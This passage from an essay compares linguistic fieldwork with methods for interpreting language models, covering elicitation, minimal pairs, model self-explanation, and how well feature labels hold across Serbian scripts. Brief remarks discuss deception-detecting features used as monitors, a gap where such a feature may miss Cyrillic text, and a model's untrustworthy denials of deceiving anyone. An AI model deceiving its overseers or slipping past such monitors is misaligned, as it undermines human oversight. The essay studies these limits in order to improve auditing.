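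This limits what both arguments can show about the interpretation of models. Suppose researchers have labelled a feature "deception". They can test that label against a rival, "crime fiction", using lies in business letters and crime novels in which nobody lies. The outcome doesn't depend on whether the model has intentions. Someone who thinks the model's outputs are strictly meaningless can describe the same test as checking whether the feature responds where people would speak of deception. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that readers give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, and often learn something true as a result. A remapped gloss of the feature predicts the same activations and effects as the ordinary one, so a monitor built on the feature would raise the alarm at the same moments under either gloss.

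Rival interpretations that differ in how they count things deserve more attention here than remappings, because people need to count AI systems. When a model writes "I", the word might apply to the trained network, to one running copy or to a single conversation. These interpretations give different answers to "How many of you are working on this?", and anyone who has already established that the model uses "how many" and "same" in the ordinary way can ask it that question.

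Some descriptions of a model depend on the philosophical dispute. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model asserts nothing. Researchers can show that a model writes false sentences in situations where a person would lie, and that a feature is active when it does, without showing that the model lied.

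## Asking speakers and asking models

Captain King could have pointed at a fish and asked for its name, instead of waiting for someone to call one *minha*. Linguists call this kind of asking elicitation, which means collecting responses to stimuli the researcher has chosen.

Some linguists distrust elicitation. Alexandra Aikhenvald, who edited a handbook on evidentials (markers that show how a speaker knows something), holds that fieldworkers should learn only from stories and conversation, because elicited sentences are unnatural and linguists impose the categories of their own languages. Matthewson, in *Semantic fieldwork*, replies with one of Aikhenvald's own questions for fieldworkers, whether a noun phrase can carry an evidential. A linguist who elicits can put an evidential on a noun phrase, describe a suitable situation and ask a speaker how the sentence sounds. Otherwise the linguist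 has to wait for an example, and if none turns up, can't tell whether the combination is ungrammatical or speakers just rarely need it. A bigger collection of stories and conversation would help, but for a small language someone has to transcribe and translate all of it.

Recorded speech is still a good check on elicited results. In *A corpus-based study of Gitksan modals*, Matthewson (2024) used 36 stories to test earlier analyses of Gitksan words similar to English "might" and "must". If a story contains a sentence that an analysis rules out, the analysis needs revising.

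### Clues and data

Bohnemeyer (2011), in *A practical epistemology for semantic elicitation in the field and elsewhere*, sorts elicitation into seven tasks.

| Task | What the linguist supplies | What the consultant gives back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion or association | a word of the consultant's language, such as a verb for cutting | related words, such as names of things one can cut |
| Translation | a sentence in the contact language | a sentence in the consultant's language |
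| Production in a scenario | a described situation | what a person would say in it |
| Description | a picture, video or object | a description of it |
| Judgment | a sentence, usually with a situation | a verdict on whether it is well formed, true or appropriate |
| Explication | a sentence | a paraphrase, or a situation that the sentence would fit |
| Demonstration | a word or sentence | an action, such as arranging a rope in the way the word describes |

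Even a natural translation can misrepresent a word's meaning. Yucatec Maya has a compound verb, made of "extinguish" and "blow", that translates naturally as "blow out" but means something like "blow at, as if to put out". Bohnemeyer tested it with a sentence meaning that someone extinguish-blew the candle but it didn't go out. Consultants did not find this contradictory, as they would have if the verb meant "blow out". Matthewson's *On the methodology of semantic fieldwork* (2004), the standard account of these methods, calls a translation "a clue rather than a result" (quoted by AnderBois and Henderson).

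Bohnemeyer is equally cautious about speakers' own definitions, which tend to describe a typical example, mix the meaning of a word with general knowledge, and leave out some of its uses. These definitions are still useful as a starting point.

A judgment is better evidence because the linguist chooses the situation the sentence has to fit. Matthewson counts a piece of data as complete only if it includes the sentence, the context, a speaker's response to a stated task, and information about the speaker. The speaker may judge whether the sentence is true or whether it is felicitous, meaning acceptable to say. Suppose a one-minute-old baby smiles for the first time and the father says, "He smiled again!" The baby did smile, but "again" is out of place because he had not smiled before.

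A linguist can conclude more from a speaker's acceptance of a sentence than from a rejection. Erlewine and Kotek (2014), in *Language reports*, summarise the rule from Matthewson's 2004 paper that a sentence a speaker accepts in a context is true there, while one the speaker rejects may be false or merely odd, so the linguist has to ask which. A speaker may also reject a sentence for reasons unrelated to language. One Hausa speaker rejected a well-formed sentence meaning that Audu, a man, was cooking beans, and explained that men don't cook.

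Bohnemeyer's "Golden Rule" is that a response becomes data only once the linguist knows how the speaker understood the task and the stimulus, and what the speaker meant by the response. One of Bohnemeyer's tests, of a Yucatec verb for singing, shows why. It relies on the fact that someone interrupted while pushing a cart has pushed a cart, but someone interrupted while drawing a circle has not drawn one. In the test scenario, Pedro was singing and stopped when Pablo interfered. Most consultants said that Pedro had not sung, which is puzzling unless the linguist knows that they normally take this form of the verb to mean "sing a song".

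### Two futures in Gitksan

Gitksan had about 523 fluent speakers in British Columbia in 2018. They can talk about the future with *dim* alone or with *yukw dim*, where *yukw* marks ongoing action. A linguist working from translations might gloss both as "will". Matthewson reports how Todorović and colleagues distinguished the two meanings in 2020.

In the first context, someone is hosting a potluck dinner and hopes that a guest will bring fry bread. You haven't planned what to bring, and you decide on the spot to offer. The consultant accepted *Dim dibagwi'yhl eejam t'ilix*, "I'll bring fry bread", but rejected the version with *yukw dim*, explaining that "it's not offering to be the one" and just says that you are going to bring it. This rules out "will" as a gloss for *yukw dim*. The consultant accepted the other sentence in the same context, so neither the context nor the mention of fry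 bread can explain the rejection.

After that verdict, *yukw dim* could still mean that the speaker already has a plan, or that the event is already certain to happen. In the second context, a bomb will explode if somebody opens a door, and you are warning a person not to touch the door. The consultant accepted "the bomb will explode" with *dim* and again rejected *yukw dim*. This rejection is consistent with both meanings, because bombs do not make plans and this explosion is not certain. But the consultant explained that with *yukw dim*, the sentence would mean that the bomb was certain to explode at some point "whether you touch the door or not". This counts against "has a plan", because the consultant could make sense of *yukw dim* with a bomb. A linguist could get a verdict on this by asking whether the consultant accepts *yukw dim* for a bomb on a timer.

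A gloss can also be ruled out when speakers accept a sentence. Gitksan speakers add *gat* to a sentence to mark it as something they heard from someone else. The word might have been limited to reports made after an event, or to announcements made before it. Hirayama and Matthewson tested the sentence "Florence went riding yesterday" with *gat* in two contexts. In one, Florence had said beforehand that she would go for a ride, and in the other, she said afterwards that she had gone. Speakers accepted the sentence in both, so neither restriction holds. These results would also fit the gloss that *gat* adds nothing. To rule that out, the linguist needs a context where speakers reject *gat*, perhaps one where the speaker watched Florence ride.

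### Storyboards and other pictures

Judging one sentence after another is tiring and unlike ordinary talk, so linguists also use storyboards. A storyboard is a cartoon strip designed so that anyone telling its story will need to express a particular meaning. The linguist goes through the pictures with the consultant, who then tells the story in their own words. To study a form that resembles the English "has eaten", the linguist would include one scene about past experience and another where an English speaker could not use the English form. Using the same strip also gives every consultant the same context. But a consultant may choose other words, so if the form doesn't appear, the linguist still has to ask for a judgment on it.

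Pictures also need interpreting. Bohnemeyer reproduces a drawing of a horse that Westerners see as galloping but Arrernte children in central Australia saw as lying dead in the dirt. AnderBois and Henderson describe a speaker of Desano, a language of the Vaupés river basin in South America, who was shown videos meant to bring out different evidentials but kept using the hearsay evidential instead of treating the events as seen. Earlier conversation and private beliefs are even harder to draw, so for many questions a spoken or written context works better.

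### Consultants who agree too much, or not with each other

In 2016, Katie Sardinha worked with four speakers of Kwak'wala, a language of the British Columbia coast, on two endings that mark the object of a verb. She would ask for a translation, swap one ending for the other, and ask whether the new sentence was acceptable. Two speakers accepted some changed sentences and rejected others. The other two came to accept almost everything, including a pattern with "afraid" that neither had produced unprompted.

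Sardinha, in *The perils of combining translation tasks and judgment tasks*, uses the recordings to attribute this to the repeated alterations rather than to politeness. One of the two began by rejecting a sentence, but added that other people might differ. Later in the session she preferred each altered sentence to her own, and finally said of one, "that's the, proper sentence", and "Not mine". Sardinha had changed every sentence the speaker gave, and the speaker seems to have concluded that her own were wrong. Inexperience does not explain this, since all four had worked with Sardinha for at least five years and were used to judgment tasks. Sardinha suggests telling consultants where the altered sentences come from, or asking for translations and judgments in different sessions.

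Consultants may disagree because they really do speak differently, or because they imagine different contexts for the sentence. In *Semantic elicitation in the field*, Pasquereau describes a case from Seri, a language of north-western Mexico. The sentence meant "Maria wrote a letter" and used a verb form that marks repeated or scattered action. Of the first five speakers, two accepted it and three rejected it. One of those three explained that the form is plural and needs several letters, and still rejected the sentence after Pasquereau offered various contexts.

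Pasquereau put the sentence to a group and let them argue. Someone suggested that Maria wrote a very long letter in several stages, and the speaker who had insisted on several letters agreed. This change of mind would be weak evidence alone, because it happened in a group and after so much prompting, but two more speakers accepted the sentence within a week. The speaker's rule was wrong, although it was a sensible summary of the usual cases. Bohnemeyer says that if no one can construct a situation where A is true and B is false, it is safe to conclude that A entails B. This example suggests some caution about that, since several fluent speakers failed to think of a letter written in stages.

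Pasquereau gives consultants three verdicts to choose from, "true", "lie" and "not a lie but could be more specific", and then asks for an explanation. The third verdict keeps them from calling a sentence false just because it leaves something out. New consultants first practise on obvious examples, such as someone saying "I am cold" on a hot July day, to make sure they understand the task.

### How experimental fieldwork should be

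Some experimental linguists think a handful of consultants is not enough. Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko want many participants who don't know the hypothesis, and many test sentences, presented in different orders to different people. Matthewson replies that research can be more or less experimental in several respects, and that more is not always better. She thinks linguists should always control the sentence and the context, and report their procedures as openly as is reasonable. They should sample speakers, count responses and run statistics as far as the language and the question allow. She sees no general need to restrict consultants to fixed responses, since a consultant limited to a number on a scale could not have made the comment about the bomb. Pasquereau gets the advantages of both by taking a fixed verdict first and then a comment.

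Fieldwork samples can be very small. Judith Tonhauser collects around five pieces of data from three to five speakers for each hypothesis, and typically reports a hypothesis only if the speakers agree on all of it. Such agreement is persuasive for a clear contrast, but readers have to trust that the linguist has not left out examples that don't fit. Matthewson admits this, and thinks the trust is justified. Larger studies also have problems. In experiments on Akan, a West African language, methods that had worked in Europe gave unexpected results that conflicted with small-scale fieldwork, partly because participants were unfamiliar with the procedure.

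Researchers who study language models can test a thousand contexts in an afternoon and publish every answer, so they have less excuse than field linguists for testing only a few contexts or leaving answers unpublished. However, a thousand answers from one model are more like a thousand answers from one consultant than like a survey of a community. Researchers can also usually avoid Sardinha's difficulty by asking for each judgment in a new conversation, where the model has no earlier sentence of its own to revise.

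### Asking a model and measuring it

A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can also do something that no fieldworker can. The model assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences that it would almost never write. For a sentence s made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, following a context c,

log P(s | c) = log P(t₁ | c) + log P(t₂ | c, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The researcher could describe the potluck dinner and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "I'll bring fry bread" and "I'm going to bring fry bread". This partly solves the problem that recorded speech may not contain the sentence a researcher needs, because the model assigns a probability to any sentence. But a sentence can be improbable because it is long or has rare words, so a low probability doesn't show that it is false or odd. Comparing the same two sentences after a second context helps, since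 a general preference for one wording should show up in both contexts.

The alternative is to ask the model which sentence is better. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking with measuring probabilities directly, using models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. They tested both methods on predicting words, judging plausibility and recognising grammatical sentences. Direct measurement generally did better, and the models' answers agreed with it less when the questions were further from plain word prediction. Those models are long out of date, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The study still matters because it showed that a model's wrong answer to a question about language did not prove that the model failed to make the distinction when using language.

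### Correct definitions with inconsistent use

The opposite failure is when a model answers a question about a word correctly and then misuses the word. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a few exam questions can show that a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which the questions can detect. A model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, so it could pass the same exam without understanding the concept. They call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Russian story.

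They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined a concept, then was asked to recognise examples of it, produce examples, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, its failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. On the recognition scale, guessing scores 1, so somewhat more than a quarter of those answers were wrong.

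Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill more than a misunderstanding of meaning. A person can know what a sonnet is and still write a bad one. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that it didn't. That looks more like a failure to apply the concept while writing than a wrong idea of rhyme. It is harder to explain failures to recognise examples this way, or another result from the same study, in which models produced an example of a concept and later, in a separate query, often denied that it was one. This inconsistency ranged from 0.02 to 0.64 across models, on a scale where 1 is again the level expected by chance. Newer models would probably do better on these concepts, but a definition is a poor test for any model trained on dictionaries and textbooks, whereas Bohnemeyer's consultants had to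 compose their own definitions.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

In the explication task, a consultant describes a situation that would make a sentence true. Mayne, Kearns, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked models for something similar in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one dataset, a model reads a description of a person and predicts whether their income is high or low. It then has to change the description so that it would make the opposite prediction. The researchers give the changed description back to the model and count the change as valid if the prediction flips.

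On the income data, an average of 97.14% of the changes were valid, but the models usually changed far more than necessary. Anyone can guess that a model will change its prediction if a part-time cleaner becomes a senior executive, so these answers reveal very little about the point at which the prediction changes. When the researchers asked for the smallest valid change, average validity fell to 36.30%, and the models tended to change too little.

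A model can therefore reliably judge clear cases and still be unable to report where it draws the boundary. The Seri speaker who insisted on several letters had a similar problem. Linguists deal with it by asking speakers to judge a series of cases, then locating the boundary themselves. Researchers can do the same with a model's predictions.

### New words for a model to explain

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord, Geirhos and colleagues (2025) gave a model a new word whose meaning they had chosen. They added the word to the vocabulary with its own vector and trained only that vector, using examples of responses with some property, such as being short, flattering or wrong. Putting the word in a request then made the model give responses with that property.

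They next asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the description mentioned "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test a description, they put it in the request in place of the new word and measured whether the responses still had the property. This is a much better check than asking whether the description sounds right, because a description the model made up to sound plausible will probably fail.

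A description can also pass the substitution test for a reason that people would not understand. For a word trained on very short answers, the model gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking for a "lack" answer did make its answers shorter, though no English speaker would describe brevity that way. Hewitt and colleagues call such expressions machine-only synonyms. The test shows that two expressions have similar effects on the model, so a researcher who wants a gloss for human readers also has to check that people would predict those effects from it. The test can also miss differences that the researcher doesn't measure. "Short" and "short and slightly rude" might produce equally short answers, and a researcher who measured only length would not notice the rudeness.

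### When a model can describe its own insides

Fieldworkers work out what a suffix contributes to a sentence by asking consultants about whole sentences with and without it, rather than by asking about its contribution directly. By that standard, it is strange to ask a model what one of its features represents, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would teach a model to answer.

Li, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer such questions. The questions covered what features respond to, how changing an internal activation would affect the output, and which parts of an input influenced an answer. The correct answers for training came from existing interpretability methods. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of the same kinds with some success. A model trained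 to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This is the best evidence here that a model can use information about its own internals, since general knowledge of how language models work would have helped both models.

These explanations repeat the errors of the methods that supplied the training answers. If the training data label the "coff" feature "references to coffee", a model will learn to give that wrong label and will score well for it. Questions about the effects of an intervention are safer, because researchers can carry out the intervention and compare the result with the model's prediction.

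Researchers can use a model as a consultant about itself on questions where they have independently checked a good sample of its answers. They can then rely on its answers to similar questions in place of measurements that would take too long to make. Accurate descriptions of its coffee features don't justify the same trust in a model's statement that it isn't deceiving anyone, because training may have rewarded that statement whether or not it was true. Until someone can check answers of that kind too, they are clues, like a consultant's translations.

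## Minimal pairs

In the potluck story, the Gitksan consultant accepted the sentence with *dim* and rejected the one with *yukw dim*. The sentences differed only in *yukw*. Two items that differ in one respect are a minimal pair. If people respond to them differently, that one difference must be the reason.

Linguists first used minimal pairs to study sounds. LibreTexts' *Contrastive distribution and minimal pairs* gives the example of "pill" and "kill", which differ only in their first sound. Because they are different words, this one pair is enough to prove that English speakers use the difference between p and k to tell words apart. Signed languages have minimal pairs too, such as two signs that differ only in the shape of the hand.

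To study meaning, the linguist changes either the sentence or the situation, keeps the other fixed, and asks a speaker for a judgment. Deciding what counts as one difference takes some knowledge of the grammar. The two Gitksan sentences also mark "I" in different places, but Matthewson counts them as a fully minimal pair because *yukw* introduces a type of clause that requires the change. With a language model, a pair can also be two runs on the same text, with an internal state changed in one of them.

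### Where did he go?

In *Semantic elicitation*, Berthelin reports a conversation that contains both kinds of pair. The consultant spoke Uummarmiutun, an Inuit dialect of Canada's Northwest Territories in which one long word can be a whole sentence. Berthelin described a man who picks up his hunting gear, puts on his boots and leaves with his hunting partner. Someone then phones his wife and asks where he is. The consultant later suggested a second situation, in which the wife sees him leave but has not seen him get ready.

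| What the wife says | Translation | She saw him get ready | She only saw him leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *anguniariaqtuq* | He went hunting | accepted | not asked |
| *anguniallaȓuq* | He can hunt | rejected | not asked |
| *anguniarungnaqtuq* | I think he went hunting | rejected | accepted |

The third column keeps the situation fixed and changes a suffix. "He went hunting" suits this situation, so the suffix *hungnaq* in the last word must add something beyond the fact that he went. The consultant explained that the wife wouldn't say the sentence with *hungnaq* because she already knows he is hunting.

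In the bottom row, the sentence stays the same and the situation changes. From the first verdict alone, Berthelin could not have been sure that the consultant rejected the word because of its meaning, since consultants also reject words that a linguist has built wrongly or mispronounced. But the consultant accepted the same word in the other situation, so it was probably built and pronounced correctly.

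These verdicts still fit two glosses of *hungnaq*, "maybe" and "very probably". To separate them, the linguist needs a situation where the wife has good but not conclusive evidence. Berthelin later concluded that the suffix covers both meanings, but not certainty.

The table also shows why a pair that differs in two respects proves nothing about either one. Suppose Berthelin had tried only *anguniariaqtuq* in the first situation and *anguniarungnaqtuq* in the second. The consultant would have accepted both, and it would have seemed that neither the suffix nor what the wife saw mattered, though both do. If Berthelin had instead tried *anguniallaȓuq* in the first situation and *anguniarungnaqtuq* in the second, the verdicts would have differed, but nobody could have told whether the suffix or the situation was responsible. The only way to find out is to test one of the missing combinations,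 which produces a minimal pair.

Even the bottom row doesn't fully meet this standard. The consultant's second situation added a snowmobile and didn't mention the hunting partner, whose presence is evidence of a hunting trip. Her comment makes it likely that seeing him get ready was what mattered, but in a strict test, both situations would include the snowmobile and neither would mention the partner.

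Speakers sometimes judge both sentences in a pair the same way. In a related dialect, North Slope Iñupiaq, Berthelin found that speakers usually accepted a sentence with the suffix *niq* wherever they accepted it without. Berthelin then asked them to explain the difference. In a sentence about a man who is good at carving, *niq* was "a further affirmation". When a father talked about his crawling baby, it suggested that he was proud and speaking to someone close. In a sentence about a man who had just crashed while parking, it meant that he "turns out" to be a bad driver. Berthelin treats these explanations as clues, since speakers don't have direct access to the rules they follow, and admits that the question that brought up emotion may have been leading. Berthelin eventually concluded that *niq* marks something the speaker has come to realise and that matters to the earlier conversation.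 "Turns out" was close to this, but a linguist who had heard only the baby example would have looked for a suffix that expresses pride.

### Which rival glosses a pair can remove

Minimal pairs can rule out only one of the three kinds of rival gloss, the separable kind. "He went hunting" and "I think he went hunting" are separable because they lead to different verdicts when the wife already knows. But a researcher has to think of a rival gloss before testing it. For example, a researcher would test a "coffee" feature on "coffin" only after suspecting that spelling mattered.

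Minimal pairs can't separate counting rivals such as "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" unless the linguist already knows how the speaker counts. They can't separate remapping rivals either. The hen before and after it was whitewashed was a minimal pair of situations, but it didn't separate the two glosses of *tak pell*.

### One language in two scripts

Fieldworkers usually change the meaning or the situation and see whether the speaker's judgment changes. Someone checking whether a feature represents a meaning also needs to change the form of a text while keeping its meaning, and check that the feature stays active. This is hard because rewording a sentence usually changes its meaning a little.

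Serbian provides unusually clean minimal pairs because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without losing anything. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this to test features of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Earlier researchers had compared scripts by writing other languages in Latin letters, and found that mostly different features became active. Karne points out that models are rarely trained on such text, so those comparisons changed both the script and how familiar the text was to the model.

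Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, about a third each from news, educational and travel writing. Each sentence appears in four variants:

- English in Latin script
- Serbian in Latin script
- Serbian in Cyrillic script
- Russian in Cyrillic script

Each variant has three conditions: the original sentence, a paraphrase, and an unrelated sentence of about the same length. That makes 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them for meaning and naturalness. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged but only 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest.

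For each text s, Karne recorded the set F(s) of features that were active at the last token. The overlap between two texts s and s′ is the Jaccard index,

J(s, s′) = |F(s) ∩ F(s′)| / |F(s) ∪ F(s′)|

which is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In a middle layer, an average of about 22 features were active on a text, so the last column of the table converts each overlap into the number of features that two such texts would share.

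| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features, out of 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | about 19 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | about 15 |
| Everything except meaning | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 12 |
| Everything, including meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | about 5 |

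The script comparison is the closest to a true minimal pair, but changing the script also changes the number of tokens. The model splits the same Serbian sentences into an average of 45 tokens in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap. The wording and language comparisons are less controlled, because a paraphrase changes both vocabulary and sentence structure, and a translation changes nearly every word.

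The comparison for meaning reverses the usual logic of a minimal pair. The English sentence and the Russian paraphrase differ in script, language and wording, so Karne attributes what their feature sets share to the meaning. The two sentences also have other things in common, such as similar length, but the unrelated Russian sentences share those too, and their overlap with the English sentence is only 0.13. Numerals are an exception, since "1960" looks the same in both languages and wouldn't appear in an unrelated sentence, but they are unlikely to account for much of the gap. The overlap for meaning was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57, and the order of the four comparisons was the same in two smaller Gemma models.

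### Do the labels hold in Serbian?

A large overlap between sets doesn't show that any particular feature has the right label. To test labels, Karne first selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. Their labels, written by Claude Sonnet, came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Karne discarded about a third of them because they described something other than content, such as spelling or a particular language.

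If the label of a remaining feature is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. Let P be the set of all selected pairs of a feature i and a sentence s, and let s_c be version c of that sentence. The miss rate is

MR(c) = (number of pairs (i, s) in P for which i is not in F(s_c)) / |P|

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
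| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian versions was 30.1%, about four times the rate for the English paraphrase. At layer 16, it was only 1.4 times the paraphrase rate, and the miss rates for the two scripts did not differ significantly. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Some features missed a sentence only in Latin script, as one labelled "diseases and conditions" did with a sentence about infectious diseases.

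Karne also tried unrelated sentences, to rule out features that were active on everything. At layer 53 the features were inactive on about 95% of these sentences, so they were responding to something specific in the originals.

The factor of four exaggerates the gap between languages because Karne tested only features that were already active on the English original. This favoured the English paraphrase, which rewords the same sentence. If Karne had selected features that were active on Serbian sentences, English might have had the higher miss rate. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have this problem, since Karne used neither Serbian version to select features. If anything, the Russian sentences should have favoured features that work in Cyrillic.

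Another limit is that Karne read the features only at the last token, which is usually a full stop. By then the model has processed the whole sentence, but a feature could be active on the word "skier" and inactive five words later. A miss means only that the feature was inactive at the end of the sentence, and a monitor that checked every token might still have detected it. For the overlap measurements, Karne also tried averaging over all the tokens and taking each feature's strongest activation, but neither method cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones.

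The most serious problem is that many of the labels didn't fit the sentences. Karne examined 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the concept in the label was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The sentence isn't about emergency preparedness, so the label was already wrong about why the feature was active in English, and the miss can't show that the feature fails to recognise emergency preparedness in Cyrillic. Karne did this check alone and the sample is small, but the result suggests that a good part of the miss rate comes from poor labels rather than from good labels that stop working in Serbian.

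The result for scripts holds despite all of this. These features can't be responding to meaning alone, since they respond differently to two spellings of the same sentence. Karne attributes the difference to the model being trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin. English is the main language of 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of under 0.3%, and a 2016 estimate put Serbian usage at roughly 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. These figures fit the order of the miss rates, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the letters' shapes from the effect of how often they appeared in the training data. Training a model on equal amounts of both scripts would separate the two effects.

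Karne worries that an auditor might rely on a feature labelled "deception" that works well in English but poorly in Cyrillic Serbian, and couldn't tell this from the label. The study didn't test a deception feature, but anyone who plans to use one can run the same test with translations of deceptive messages, preferably reading the feature's activation at every token.

### Toasters, kettles and wrens

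Pairs of sentences can also test what a model knows about the things its words refer to. He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *XCOMPS*, translated an English set of such pairs, COMPS, into 17 other languages. The set covers 521 concepts. In each pair, a property stays fixed and the noun changes, so that one sentence is true and the other false. The true sentence might be "A toaster is used for heating food", and the false one has one of four kinds of replacement for "toaster":

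- a coffee maker, which belongs to the same category
- a refrigerator, which shares other properties with a toaster
- a kettle, which people mention in similar contexts
- a wren, chosen at random

The choice of replacement determines which rival explanations the pair can exclude. A mere association between toasters and food would lead a model to prefer the toaster to the wren, but not to the refrigerator, which is also associated with food.

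He and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in three ways. They asked it which item had the property, compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences, and trained a simple classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using the model's activations. The model scored high only when the replacement noun was random, and noticeably lower when the two nouns were related. It also did worse in languages with less training text, even though the concepts were the same. The probabilities and the classifier gave closely correlated results.

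These results fit a model that encodes roughly what a toaster is but less clearly what distinguishes it from other kitchen equipment. However, the pairs are not fully minimal, because "toaster" and "wren" also differ in how common they are. Comparing only the probability of "is used for heating food" after each noun would remove the effect of frequency. Some of the related nouns also make the false sentence less clearly false. A kettle heats water, so a person might hesitate over the kettle sentence but not the wren one.

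Comparing languages is harder still. In the study by He and colleagues, scores were lowest in languages that build long words from many parts, such as Turkish and Hungarian, and highest in Vietnamese and Chinese, where words hardly change form. But these languages also differ in how much text the model learned from, and two languages are too few to represent each type. GPT-4o helped with the translations and wrote the final sentences, and the published Spanish and Dutch examples lack the article a speaker would put before "toaster". Both sentences in a pair have this fault, so it doesn't favour either answer, but it could make one language harder than another.

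### Verbs in the speech children hear

Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, dealt with the problem of rare words by replacing each verb with one of similar frequency in the same grammatical form. One of their pairs is "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" and the same sentence with "try" instead of "sit". The model is right if it gives the original sentence the higher probability.

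They used these pairs to compare small models, each trained on about 10 million tokens of one kind of English: speech to children, adult conversation, a mixture of British writing, or Wikipedia. They also trained versions of each model on altered text, so the models themselves formed pairs that differed only in their training text. Linguists cannot make the same comparison with children, because any two children differ in more than the language they hear.

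The models trained on speech to children chose the right verb 92.9% of the time. When Padovani and colleagues shuffled the words within each training sentence, accuracy fell by 13 percentage points. It fell by about the same amount for models trained on adult conversation, which counts against an earlier proposal that speech to children is specially suited to learning verbs without grammar. It fell by a further 3.2 points for British writing and by a further 1.2 for Wikipedia. Sentence length may explain part of the difference between speech and writing, because shuffling disrupts short sentences less. Sentences addressed to children averaged under five words, and written ones about 20.

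In all four kinds of text, shuffling the words hurt the models' performance more than replacing the nouns, adjectives and adverbs around the verbs. Padovani and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on word order than on which words occur together. But the shuffling was also a more severe change, since it disturbed almost every sentence, while the replacements changed only about 10% of the words in speech to children and 26% in Wikipedia.

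A fieldworker would ask a speaker to judge each pair. Padovani and colleagues had 140,000 pairs for each kind of text, too many to check this way, and they acknowledge that some replacements may be acceptable. If "eat" had replaced "sit", for example, both sentences would have been fine. The average scores are therefore more reliable than the scores for particular verbs.

A model can also choose "sit" over "try" without knowing what "sit" means, because it only has to associate "sit" with "stool". The pair doesn't test whether the model can distinguish "sit" from "perch" or "crouch". Padovani and colleagues found that models did well only on pairs from the kind of text they had trained on, and took this as a sign that the models had learned how verbs behave in that kind of text. It also suggests that the models had learned rather little about meaning, since "sit" means much the same in Wikipedia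 as in everyday speech, and a person who had learned the word entirely from books would still choose it over "try" when offered a stool. Unfamiliar vocabulary in the other texts may account for some of the failures.

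## Telling one meaning from several

In British English, people can sit on a stool, sit an exam and sit on a committee. Asking someone to choose between "sit" and "try" can't show whether they have one meaning for all three uses or a separate meaning for each. Dictionary writers have to decide, because a gloss that is too general predicts uses that speakers reject, and a gloss that is too narrow misses uses they accept.

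A word that applies to two kinds of thing doesn't always have two senses. Zwicky and Sadock, in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1975), give the example "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State". The English word "sister" has one sense that covers both older and younger sisters, though some languages have a separate word for each. But "They saw her duck" is ambiguous, because "duck" can mean either a bird or a movement. Linguists have several tests for less obvious cases.

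### True and false of the same animal

A word with two senses can be true of something in one sense and false of it in the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one, so a breeder can say "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" without contradiction. "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is a contradiction, which suggests that "lion" has only the general sense.

This test can also suggest a second sense where there is none. In a light drizzle, many people will agree that it is raining and it isn't, but only because "raining" has no sharp boundary. Trying a clear case helps distinguish this vagueness from a second sense. Nobody says that it is raining and it isn't in a downpour, whereas the breeder's sentence works even for an animal that is plainly female.

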